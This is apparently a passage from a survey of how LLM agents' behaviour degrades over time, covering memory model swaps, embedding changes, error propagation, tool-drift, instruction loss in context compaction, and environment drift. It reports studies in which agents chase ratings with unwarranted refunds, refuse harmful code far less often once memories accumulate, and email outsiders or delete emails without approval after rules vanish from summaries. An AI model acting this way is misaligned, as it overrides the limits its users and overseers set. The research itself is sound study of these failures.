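A fact lost because of a model swap looks exactly like an ordinary write error, so the three conditions cannot tell them apart. The researchers therefore compared two runs of the same timeline. In one run, at session 30, they replaced the model that maintains the memory. The new model took over the store unchanged and did all the later writing, while the old model continued to answer the questions. In the other run, the old model did both jobs throughout. The *maintenance loss* is the share of early facts (those in memory at session 8) that survive to session 50 in the run without the swap, minus the share that survive in the run with it. A negative value means that the swap saved facts the old model would have lost.

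This experiment isolates delayed onset. Just after the swap, both runs have the same store and the same model reading it, so the agent behaves identically in both. Any later difference must come from what the new model writes after the swap. A test on the day of the swap would therefore have found no difference, even with a copy of the live store.

The outcome depended on the memory system and the direction of the swap. The table shows the results for the three memories that a model rewrites, next to each model's compression loss when it runs the same memory alone.

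| Memory | Swap at session 30 | Old model's own loss | New model's own loss | Extra loss from the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed | gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Self-managed | gpt-6-luna to gpt-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Self-managed | Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Self-managed | Haiku 5.5 to Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Summarize | gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna | 0.88 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
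| Summarize | gpt-6-luna to gpt-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Summarize | Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Summarize | Haiku 5.5 to Haiku 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Consolidating | gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Consolidating | gpt-6-luna to gpt-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Consolidating | Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Consolidating | Haiku 5.5 to Haiku 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

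After a swap, the memory moves toward the level of loss that the new model reaches by itself, so more facts are lost if the new model has a higher loss than the old one, and fewer if it has a lower loss. The change is in the expected direction in eleven of the twelve rows and is zero in the other. This happens because no part of these memories is permanent. The current model rewrites the summary or edits the notebook every session, so each old fact has to pass through the new model repeatedly.

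Swapping in a model that takes better notes can save only part of the memory. The new model cannot recover facts lost by session 30, because the user stated them only in the first eight sessions, which it never sees. For the same reason, putting the old model back after a harmful swap would stop further damage, but restoring the missing facts would require an earlier copy of the memory store.

The largest loss came from an ordinary upgrade to a newer model in the same family. When Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, 64% of the facts that had reached the memory by session 8 were missing at the end and would have survived without the swap. A newer model can evidently be worse at maintaining memory. Summary length may be part of the reason, since the harness cuts any summary that exceeds its limit and a wordier model would lose more facts, but the experiment does not establish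 this.

The individual figures are rough. Most rest on 18 timelines, which share some background conversations, and results varied widely between timelines. A simple calculation from the published spread puts the two GPT results for the Self-managed notebook about three standard errors from zero, and the loss of 0.24 for Summarize about two. The other GPT results could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues give no spread for Claude, and the runs with Haiku 4.5 cover only 12 timelines.

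For the retrieval and agentic stores, the extra loss was between −0.01 and 0.03 in every swap. (Naive RAG was excluded because no model writes its store.) In these systems the new model mostly adds items and leaves the old ones alone. Almost all the small changes were in Mem0, which lets the model update and delete existing items. A swap would therefore be less risky for the vendor of the invoice assistant if its harness stored the bookkeeper's messages as received and searched them. But the measure covers only whether a fact is still in the store. Because the old model kept answering, it does not show whether a new model would find or understand the fact.

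### A new model reading old notes

In a normal upgrade, the new model also takes over reading the notes, which changes behavior at once. Goyal and Ray tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model wrote notes on the 48 histories, then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

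| Notes written by | Accuracy with Llama reading | Accuracy with Qwen reading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

The quality of the notes mattered far more than which model read them. Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama gained 9.9 points from using Qwen's. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes had retained 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 64.5%. An operator who upgraded from Llama to Qwen would have seen the score fall slightly, from 37.6% to 33.9%, and might have blamed Qwen for gaps in the notes Llama had written.

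Goyal and Ray predicted that a model swap would lower scores for notes by more than five points, averaged over both directions. The average change was smaller because a gain in one direction nearly cancelled the loss in the other. They recommend testing the swap in the direction the operator plans to make it.

Style played little part, as accuracy did not improve when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own manner. Repairing the notes without the original history also failed: in both directions, it never brought a reader to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes in any of the 48 histories. With the original history, Qwen reached that mark in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of 76 cents each. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit before it finished. Keeping the original conversations is therefore a useful safeguard, though it also means keeping any private information they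 contain.

The swap hardly affected a third format, in which the models filled in records with fixed fields (project, deadline, date). Accuracy changed by about a tenth of a point or less. The researchers had designed the fields around the facts in their own test, which made the task easier than it would be for a company with untidy data. Still, the format would suit Marlow's discount, because separate fields for the percentage and the number of days would make it hard for a new model to write just "offers discount".

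Lessons about how to work seem to transfer better than compressed facts. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents performed better with memories written by other models than with no memory, whether the memories passed from a stronger model to a weaker one or the reverse. Memories from the same model worked best. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that inherited histories can also change how a model acts, not only what it recalls.

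### Changing the embedding model

Retrieval stores have a weak point that the swap at session 30 did not affect. To search by meaning, a harness uses an *embedding model*, a separate and usually small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The harness computes each stored item's vector once and keeps it in an index. For each question, it computes the question's vector and returns the items whose vectors are closest.

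The numbers have no meaning outside the model that produced them. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the old model uses the first for "about discounts" and the second for "about deliveries". It gives the Marlow note (0.9, 0.1) and a note on delivery times (0.1, 0.9). The new model happens to use the two positions the other way around, so a question about discounts becomes (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the products. The question scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 against the Marlow note and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 against the delivery note. The search returns the delivery note, although every stored text is intact.

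In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) measured the effect on collections of a million items. Queries embedded with the new model retrieved 59% to 72% as many of the right texts from an index built with the old model as from a completely rebuilt index. When the index was built with a much older and simpler embedding model, the figure was 21%.

If the old and new embedding models produce vectors of different lengths, the database can reject the query and someone may notice the error. If the lengths match, nothing fails visibly. Goyal and Ray replaced version 1.0 of an embedding model with version 1.5, both of which produce vectors of 1,024 numbers. Answers were correct 42.6% of the time with the old index, 47.5% with an index that was half old and half new, and 54.5% after a full rebuild, so stopping halfway lost nearly 60% of the improvement. The two versions are closely related and their vectors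 largely agree, so mixing less similar models would presumably do worse.

This is a dormant fault by the fresh-copy test. The mismatch exists from the moment of the update, but it does harm only when a question depends on an item stored before the update. An agent with an empty store passes any test for the mismatch, because the new model produces all its vectors. A deployed agent with older memories could recall last week's conversations normally but fail to find what the bookkeeper told it in January, before the update.

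To avoid the rebuild, Vejendla trained an *adapter*, a small function that translates new vectors into the old model's system, and recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's results on text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counter in *When the Bill Falls* that an adapter is worthwhile only if it beats the old model, since an operator can keep the old model's results by doing nothing. In one typical upgrade, the old model found 94.7% as many relevant texts as the new one, while the best of five kinds of adapter found 64% as many. An adapter beat the old model in only one of the model pairs they tested, and by a negligible margin.

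The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Vejendla used documents as test questions and took the new model's own search results as the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues counted the texts that people had judged relevant, which is closer to what a user wants.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using the old index to find candidates, which the new model then encodes and ranks. In the same upgrade, this came within a quarter of a percentage point of the new model's quality after encoding about 26% of the collection. But it only postpones the remaining work, since the old index is still needed until the new model has processed every document. That takes days of computing for hundreds of millions of documents, but Goyal and Ray rebuilt the index for one agent's whole history for about 1.3 cents.

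## How stored text changes what an agent does

An agent can also go wrong when its memory is intact and its search works, because stored text affects what it does as well as what it knows. The agent can copy an old case, or treat a personal remark as a preference and apply it in the wrong place. When the harness summarizes a long session, it may also leave out an instruction that had been restraining the agent.

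### Copying past work

Many harnesses save each finished task with a record of what the agent did, and show the model the most similar old cases when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that work this way. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plots a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled the retrieved case, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. The researchers call this *experience-following*.

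Copying an old output helps only if it was right, so the researchers compared four policies for what to store. Each agent began with the same 100 or 180 records under every policy, then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks done correctly.

| What the harness stores | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
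| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judges good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that match the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The four versions of an agent start identical, so testing them on the first task could not reveal a difference. Over the whole run, agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new in two of the three jobs, and no better in the third. Performance kept improving with the strictest filter.

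Xiong and colleagues tested whether errors spread through the memory by running the driving agent again with the same retrieved cases, but with correct outputs in place of the agent's own. When the harness stored everything, or relied on a language model's judgment of what to store, the agent fell further and further behind this error-free version. The agent copied errors from stored examples, and the harness stored the copies as new examples. The researchers call this *error propagation*. With the strict filter, the agent caught up with the error-free version after about 2,000 tasks.

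The invoice assistant could have the same problem after its first wrong payment to Marlow. If the harness saves that payment as a completed case, restoring the original note about the discount may not be enough, because the next search could return both the correct note and a worked example of ignoring it. The vendor would also have to remove the bad payments from memory.

The strict filter relied on correct answers, which an operator rarely has when a task finishes. The language model used in its place had mixed results, and it did even worse at deciding what to delete. Xiong and colleagues tried removing records that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% under the strict standard, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model judged the results. The researchers think the model sometimes discarded good examples. A larger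 memory was not always better, since the patient-records agent did best (42.9%) with a store trimmed to 248 records.

In the July 2026 final version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues point out that the results of later tasks can serve as labels for earlier ones without extra labeling work. If tasks that copy a record tend to fail, the record is suspect even if it looked correct. Such a label can arrive late, though. The wholesaler learned of the first wrong payment after 21 days, and the assistant could have copied the record of it many times by then.

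Most of these results come from the older GPT-4o-mini. The same link between similar tasks and similar outputs appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but a current model may be better at recognizing a bad example.

### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Filtering by results also assumes that the results measure what the operator wants. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term *misevolution* for what happens when an agent that improves itself from experience becomes harmful in the process. In one experiment, they simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, then started to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.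 A filter that kept only highly rated cases would have kept the refund case.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which memories of past success favored a bad action, and tested seven models on them. No model acted unsafely without the memories, but with them, leading models of 2025 chose the harmful or unwanted action more than 60% of the time. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good feedback told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. The cases were designed to tempt the models, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary customer service.

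Memory can weaken an agent's refusals even when the stored work is harmless. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers compared the agent with one that had no memory, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the strategies from that of any additional text about coding.

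When agents were told to treat memories as references rather than rules, the coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9%, and unsafe choices in the tempting cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Neither rate returned to its level without memory.

Agents can also store programs they have written. In another example from the same work, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool looked for items such as names and phone numbers but missed ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. The medical data triggered this dormant fault.

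### Preferences in the wrong place

Some stored text is true and useful in one setting but harmful in another. Suppose an agent has stored a user's remark that they skim novels. Later the agent has to merge a large product catalog into a live shop, and the merging tool offers a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check of the data. The remark is irrelevant to this choice but can still push the agent toward "quick". Dabas, Jeong and colleagues call this *tool-drift* in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), and they built a benchmark, MEMDRIFT, to measure it.

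MEMDRIFT has 105 scenarios from seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each pairs a work task with five or six memories from the user's private life that reflect one of five tendencies: impatience, thrift, love of simplicity, comfort with risk, or a wish to act without supervision. The agent does the same task with these biased memories, with neutral memories of similar length and detail, and with no memories. The *degradation rate* is the fraction of a tool's critical settings that are worse, under a fixed rule, than the values the agent chose without memory. If a tool has four such settings and two get worse, the rate is 0.5.

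Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. A small share of biased memories in the store produced nearly the full effect. The change can therefore begin suddenly, with a single remark, and stay invisible until the agent next uses a tool with a matching setting. A fresh copy of the agent would choose correctly because the remark is not in its memory.

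The benchmark measures how badly stored text can affect agents, not how often this happens in practice, as Dabas and colleagues acknowledge. A program rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximize the drift in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove these overlaps, 85% of the original effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

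The researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings that a personal preference could affect. When they tested a sample, they induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case, an agent made a new software project public instead of private, which would have exposed code covered by US health-privacy law.

Dabas and colleagues found a possible explanation in the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which they recorded just before it filled in a critical setting. The biased memories shifted that activity in the same direction as an explicit order to favor, for example, the cheapest option. Reversing the shift restored the correct value in 49 of 66 cases. The model was apparently treating a remark about private life as a general instruction. Memory software can make this confusion worse by dropping a remark's context when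 storing it, so that "hates waiting in restaurants" might become "prefers speed".

Telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories. A separate filter, which removes irrelevant memories before the model sees them, caught every biased memory in MEMDRIFT, but the private memories there are easy to recognize because they have nothing to do with the work. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. It missed connections like the one between a user's admiration for the philosopher Peter Singer and a request for a meal plan, which should probably be vegetarian. A filter that makes such errors might remove the Marlow discount along with the bookkeeper's holiday plans. But it ran on a small model with 8 billion weights,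 and a larger one might do better at a higher cost.

### Instructions that disappear in a summary

Compaction can cause the opposite problem by removing text that the agent needs to behave correctly. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. When a user asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, it refuses. It then works through a long series of files, and the harness summarizes the session. The summary covers the work but leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

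Chen tested seven models on nine tasks of this kind. Each session contained a rule, a stretch of unrelated work and finally a request that the rule forbade. Without the rule, the models carried out the request 47% of the time, since most of the requests were ordinary. They never did so with the rule still in view, but did so 30% of the time after a single compaction. For 81 of the compacted sessions, other models judged whether the rule was still present. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 sessions where it was present, and broke it in 40% of the 63 where it was missing.

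Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not deleting a live database. Models often follow the general rules without a reminder because they learned them in training, but they can get a company's spending limit only from their context. A safety test made up of obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the increase.

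Chen's summaries were deliberately short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports heavy losses under more realistic conditions, using Claude Code's summarization prompt on 20 real agent configurations. After one round of summarization, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10%. Losing rules at the first round's rate would have left only 4% after five, so the rules that survived the first round were somewhat more durable than the rest. In Chen's experiment, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

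Compaction can also remove instructions that users give in passing. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modeled an experiment on a reported incident. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval in any of 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

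In a larger test by the same researchers, compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. That average includes two simple methods that kept none. Many of the long sessions were also unrelated conversations joined together, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an early instruction as no longer relevant. But on 126 instructions from real software projects, the best method kept only 28.6%. In one set of sessions, about 90% of instructions survived when the session was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer did at 100,000.

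### When the update changes the summarizer

In most harnesses the same model does the work and writes the summaries. Chen separated the two jobs, using three models and the five tasks with company-specific rules. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 sessions per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acting | GLM-5.1 acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
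|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM seemed reliable when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half of the sessions when it worked from another model's.

A model update can therefore cause a failure that appears only later. Suppose a company uses GLM as both agent and summarizer and switches both to DeepSeek. On these tasks, violations would rise from 7% to 93%. But a test in a short session on the day of the switch would find none, because both models obey a rule that is still in their context. The delay would last until after the first compaction, when someone made a request that the rule forbids. That could take an hour for a busy agent, or months if the rule rarely applies. The company could avoid most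 of the increase by keeping GLM as the summarizer, which would hold violations to 13%.

### Losing the place in a task

Lost rules and facts explain only part of what goes wrong after compaction. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can look up almost anything again. The agent's performance still fell as they tightened the limit on context. At moderate limits, summarizing the history was no better than cutting off the oldest part. Summarizing helped only at the tightest limit, where the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% without.

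The researchers suggest that a summary records what has happened but makes it less clear where the agent is in the task. They sampled the agent's next action many times and compared the results with those from its full history. On a scale where 0 means identical behavior, the difference was 0.149 when the most recent steps were kept word for word, 0.233 when they were summarized, and 0.289 when they were left out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the effect those steps had on the agent's next action.

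Min and colleagues restarted the agent from each of 590 points, both with and without compaction. After compaction, its first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail with an error, and in later steps it more often repeated calls it had already made. It also had trouble recognizing that it had finished. When the task was complete, an agent with a very short summary stopped in 45% of trials, compared with 67% for one with the full history.

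Compaction also made some tasks unreliable without making them impossible. As the limit tightened, the share of tasks the agent solved in both of two runs fell much faster than the share it solved in at least one. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern over three runs. An operator who tries each task once could easily miss this change.

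### Keeping rules out of the summary

Storing rules separately can keep them from being lost in summaries. Chen's method, *constraint pinning*, copies each rule into a protected list and adds the list back after every compaction. It used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, as they carried out 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation. Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's instructions and append them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted every line of an agent's knowledge by type, kept safety rules word for word and compressed the rest, which retained 96% of the rules over five rounds.

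An operator can also put a rule in the system prompt, which many harnesses leave out of compaction. Chen found no increase in violations for rules there, but increases of 33 to 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output. At the wholesaler, however, only the vendor can edit the system prompt, so the bookkeeper's instructions arrive as ordinary messages, which the harness summarizes.

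Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated clearly enough to copy. Pinned rules also need maintenance. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to hold payments to a supplier during a dispute, someone has to delete the pinned instruction when the dispute ends, or the assistant will keep holding the payments.

An agent may break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced unauthorized deletions from 30 sessions in 100 to 13. Some deletions perhaps continued because some summaries had already described the task as deleting emails. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, but keep following instructions to do something. Gamage thinks the main cause is that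 a prohibition near the start competes with more and more later text for the model's attention, but could not rule out that examples in the conversation also help. An agent that must end each message with a reference number produces a new example every time it complies, while an agent that must avoid bullet points produces no visible example. Either way, it makes sense to repeat a prohibition close to the latest messages.

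### Whether drift keeps growing

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) presents the most dramatic figures suggesting that agents get worse the longer they run. It reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, the need for human intervention triples, and the first signs of decline appear after a median of 73 interactions. It also reports that the decline speeds up over time.

These figures come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, with agents modeled on GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, rather than from deployed agents. Rath used the simulation's own parameters to define correct behavior, so the results depend on the simulation's assumptions about drift, and their statistical significance shows only that the simulated groups differed. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath divided the workflows into stable and drifting ones with an index that includes human interventions and disagreement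 between agents, and then reported that the drifting ones had more of both. Rath describes the results as projections, and the 42% fall in success is not evidence about real systems. The paper's list of twelve things to monitor, such as how often an agent uses each tool and how long its replies are, could still be useful.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift tends to level off. They measured how far the word probabilities of three open-weight models were from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation, a distance they write as D. They then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

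D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

If b is negative, the distance D tends to shrink when it is large and grow when it is small, and it settles at −a/b, where the change is zero. With a = 4 and b = −0.2, for example, D settles at 20. The estimated settling point for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4, and reminding the model of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6.

The conversations lasted only about ten turns and used no memory from other sessions, so they cannot show what happens over months. The fitted line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation alone makes b negative. An unusually high reading is normally followed by a lower one, even if the average is slowly rising. A stable distance can also be large. In a test with increasingly contradictory instructions, Llama 3.1 8B leveled off at about 17.5, while GPT-4.1 stayed near 0.7. The benefit of reminders is the more practical result,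 and it fits the experiments with pinned rules.

Better evidence against a steady decline comes from real work. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 long sessions with coding agents, donated by 29 people and mostly spent on software projects. The sessions included 169 compactions, and the longest had 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied the state of a session at different points and asked the copy unrelated questions, so that the questions could not affect the session itself. A model asked for its favorite programming language might say it has no preferences in a new conversation, but answer "Python" after hours of coding.

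In a session of 9,643 agent steps, this change of manner was present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily over the next eleven. Compaction neither reliably reversed it nor made it worse. Of 23 models that continued from the same session, 17 changed by at least 0.3 points on a three-point scale. When the models continued the same task, their tool calls were more accurate with the session history than without it, probably because it contained useful details. In plain conversation, they wrote longer answers with the history and more often ignored formatting instructions.

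The study concerns tone and format more than correct decisions, and each session was a single piece of work, so it does not contradict the losses that Xiong and colleagues found as errors built up over thousands of tasks. It shows that an agent with a long history can change early and then stay much the same. A test that started from part of a real session would probably reveal such a change on the day of an update.

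## When the world changes around an unchanged model

An unchanged agent can also start to fail because the invoices, tools and rules it works with have changed since its release. This is called *environment drift*. Statisticians studied it long before language-model agents existed, and they distinguish two forms.

### Data drift and concept drift

Let X be an input and Y the right answer to it. The probability of meeting a particular pair at time t has two factors:

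P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) · P_t(Y | X)

*Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for detecting drift, defines *data drift* as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, and *concept drift* as a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of right answers for a given input. If suppliers start to send photographs of their invoices instead of PDFs, that is data drift, because the wholesaler owes the same amount either way. If Marlow Steel ends its 2% discount for prompt payment, that is concept drift, because the right payment on an identical $1,000 invoice, paid promptly, rises from $980 to $1,000. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in P(X, Y), including a change in the inputs alone.

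*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that concept drift makes old answers wrong, so a model has to be updated to stay accurate. For an agent, a corrected note may be enough. Data drift does harm only if the model is weak on the inputs that become common. Suppose a model reads 99% of PDFs correctly but only 80% of photos. If 2% of invoices are photos and the rest are PDFs, its accuracy is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 80% = 98.6%. If the share of photos rises to 40%, its accuracy falls to 91.4%.

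The fresh-copy test separates the two cases. A fresh copy of the model would misread the same photos, and would have misread them on release day, so the data drift triggered a dormant fault. The old answer about Marlow's discount was right on release day, so that fault is externally triggered.

### Models that stayed accurate for a year

Before agents were common, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) measured how ordinary prediction models age. The study tested four standard types of model, including a linear model and a neural network, on each of 32 datasets. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, delays at hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks.

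In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t0, then tested it on data from dT days later without retraining it. They ran 20,000 simulations and computed the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means that its squared error has doubled.

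Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some declines were gradual, but others came abruptly after a long period of good performance. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the spread of errors widened and bad predictions became more common, but the median error hardly changed. Errors on some flight and hospital data also rose and fell with the seasons, although the data had no visible seasonal pattern.

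Vela and colleagues conclude that this aging is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. Their evidence does not establish this, because the expected error of a fixed model depends only on the model and on the distribution P(X, Y), and so cannot rise unless that distribution changes. They deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, but the data could still have changed slowly, or in how the variables relate to one another. Their evidence does show that the same drift can make one model fail while another keeps working, so an alarm that responds only to drift in the data would be a poor guide to failure.

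Later work also found that how well a model keeps its accuracy depends on how it is trained. In tests of clinical prediction models, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that a model trained only on the latest year of data degraded by 11.5% over two years, compared with 2.64% for one designed to withstand drift. A third model degraded by 1.77% over eight years but had the lowest worst-case accuracy when new. *LAVA* (2024) reports that a model predicting how long virtual machines will run in a data center had stable accuracy for several months, but needed retraining about once a month to stay highly accurate as new kinds of work arrived.

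### Tools that change version

An agent's tools are part of its environment, and they change quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 515 published tool packages that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. In the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Keeping a tool at the same version does not fully prevent such changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent test requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks and found that seven changed their responses even though their version numbers stayed the same.

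Unlike a missing tool, some changes produce no error. For example, Python's function for adding up a list of numbers is more accurate in recent versions, so its results may no longer match totals already stored in a ledger. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in Python and two other systems. For 52 affected tasks, they tried every repair that could be built from a fixed set of code fragments. A check with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release notes, cut this to 6.5%. The extra input helped less when a commercial model, GPT-5.6-luna, wrote whole programs. Of its wrong programs that ran without errors, 48% still passed.

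To measure how well agents handle changes to their tools, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tools in 123 packages over five rounds, imitating real changes by developers. Twelve models attempted the same 201 tasks at three stages, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The table shows the three models that did best on the original tools.

| Model | Original tools | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
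|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |

A small change in wording could cause trouble. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it asked for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. A new description of the ticket tool mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, searched only one pair of stations, and scored 5.

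The researchers had selected tasks that were solvable with the original tools, which may explain part of the decline. They also tested real older versions of 50 packages, and the same three models scored 4% to 12% lower on these than on the current versions. This confirms that the version affects agents' performance, but it does not show that real updates make tasks harder, because the test replaced current versions with older ones.

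Studies disagree about which changes lower performance most. In Liu and colleagues' test, adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a simulated online shop. GPT-5 completed 56% of task steps with the original tools, 65% after the shop gained new functions, 77% after it gained shortcuts, and 45% after the researchers removed tools. The removal also raised the average number of tool calls from 8.1 to 20.6, as GPT-5 kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

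Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Liu and colleagues kept the tasks the same and mostly removed redundant tools, so a new tool was often just a distraction. Li and colleagues wrote new tasks for each version of the shop, so new tools could help an agent, but their scores mix the effects of the new tools and the new tasks.

Agents that learn from experience do not necessarily keep up with changes in their tools. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) kept users' goals fixed while the tools passed through six versions. The best system completed 42.3% of tasks. Methods for learning reusable skills helped at first, but their advantage did not consistently last as the tools changed. Even an agent that still completes its tasks can fall behind if it keeps using a familiar tool after a more efficient one appears.

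### Redesigned pages and outdated experience

*MAGNET* (2026) describes two kinds of redesign faced by agents that operate websites and phone apps. In appearance drift, a button may look different, and in workflow drift, the steps for a task such as changing the currency may be in a new order. Either can make an agent perform worse when it relies on experience that used to help.

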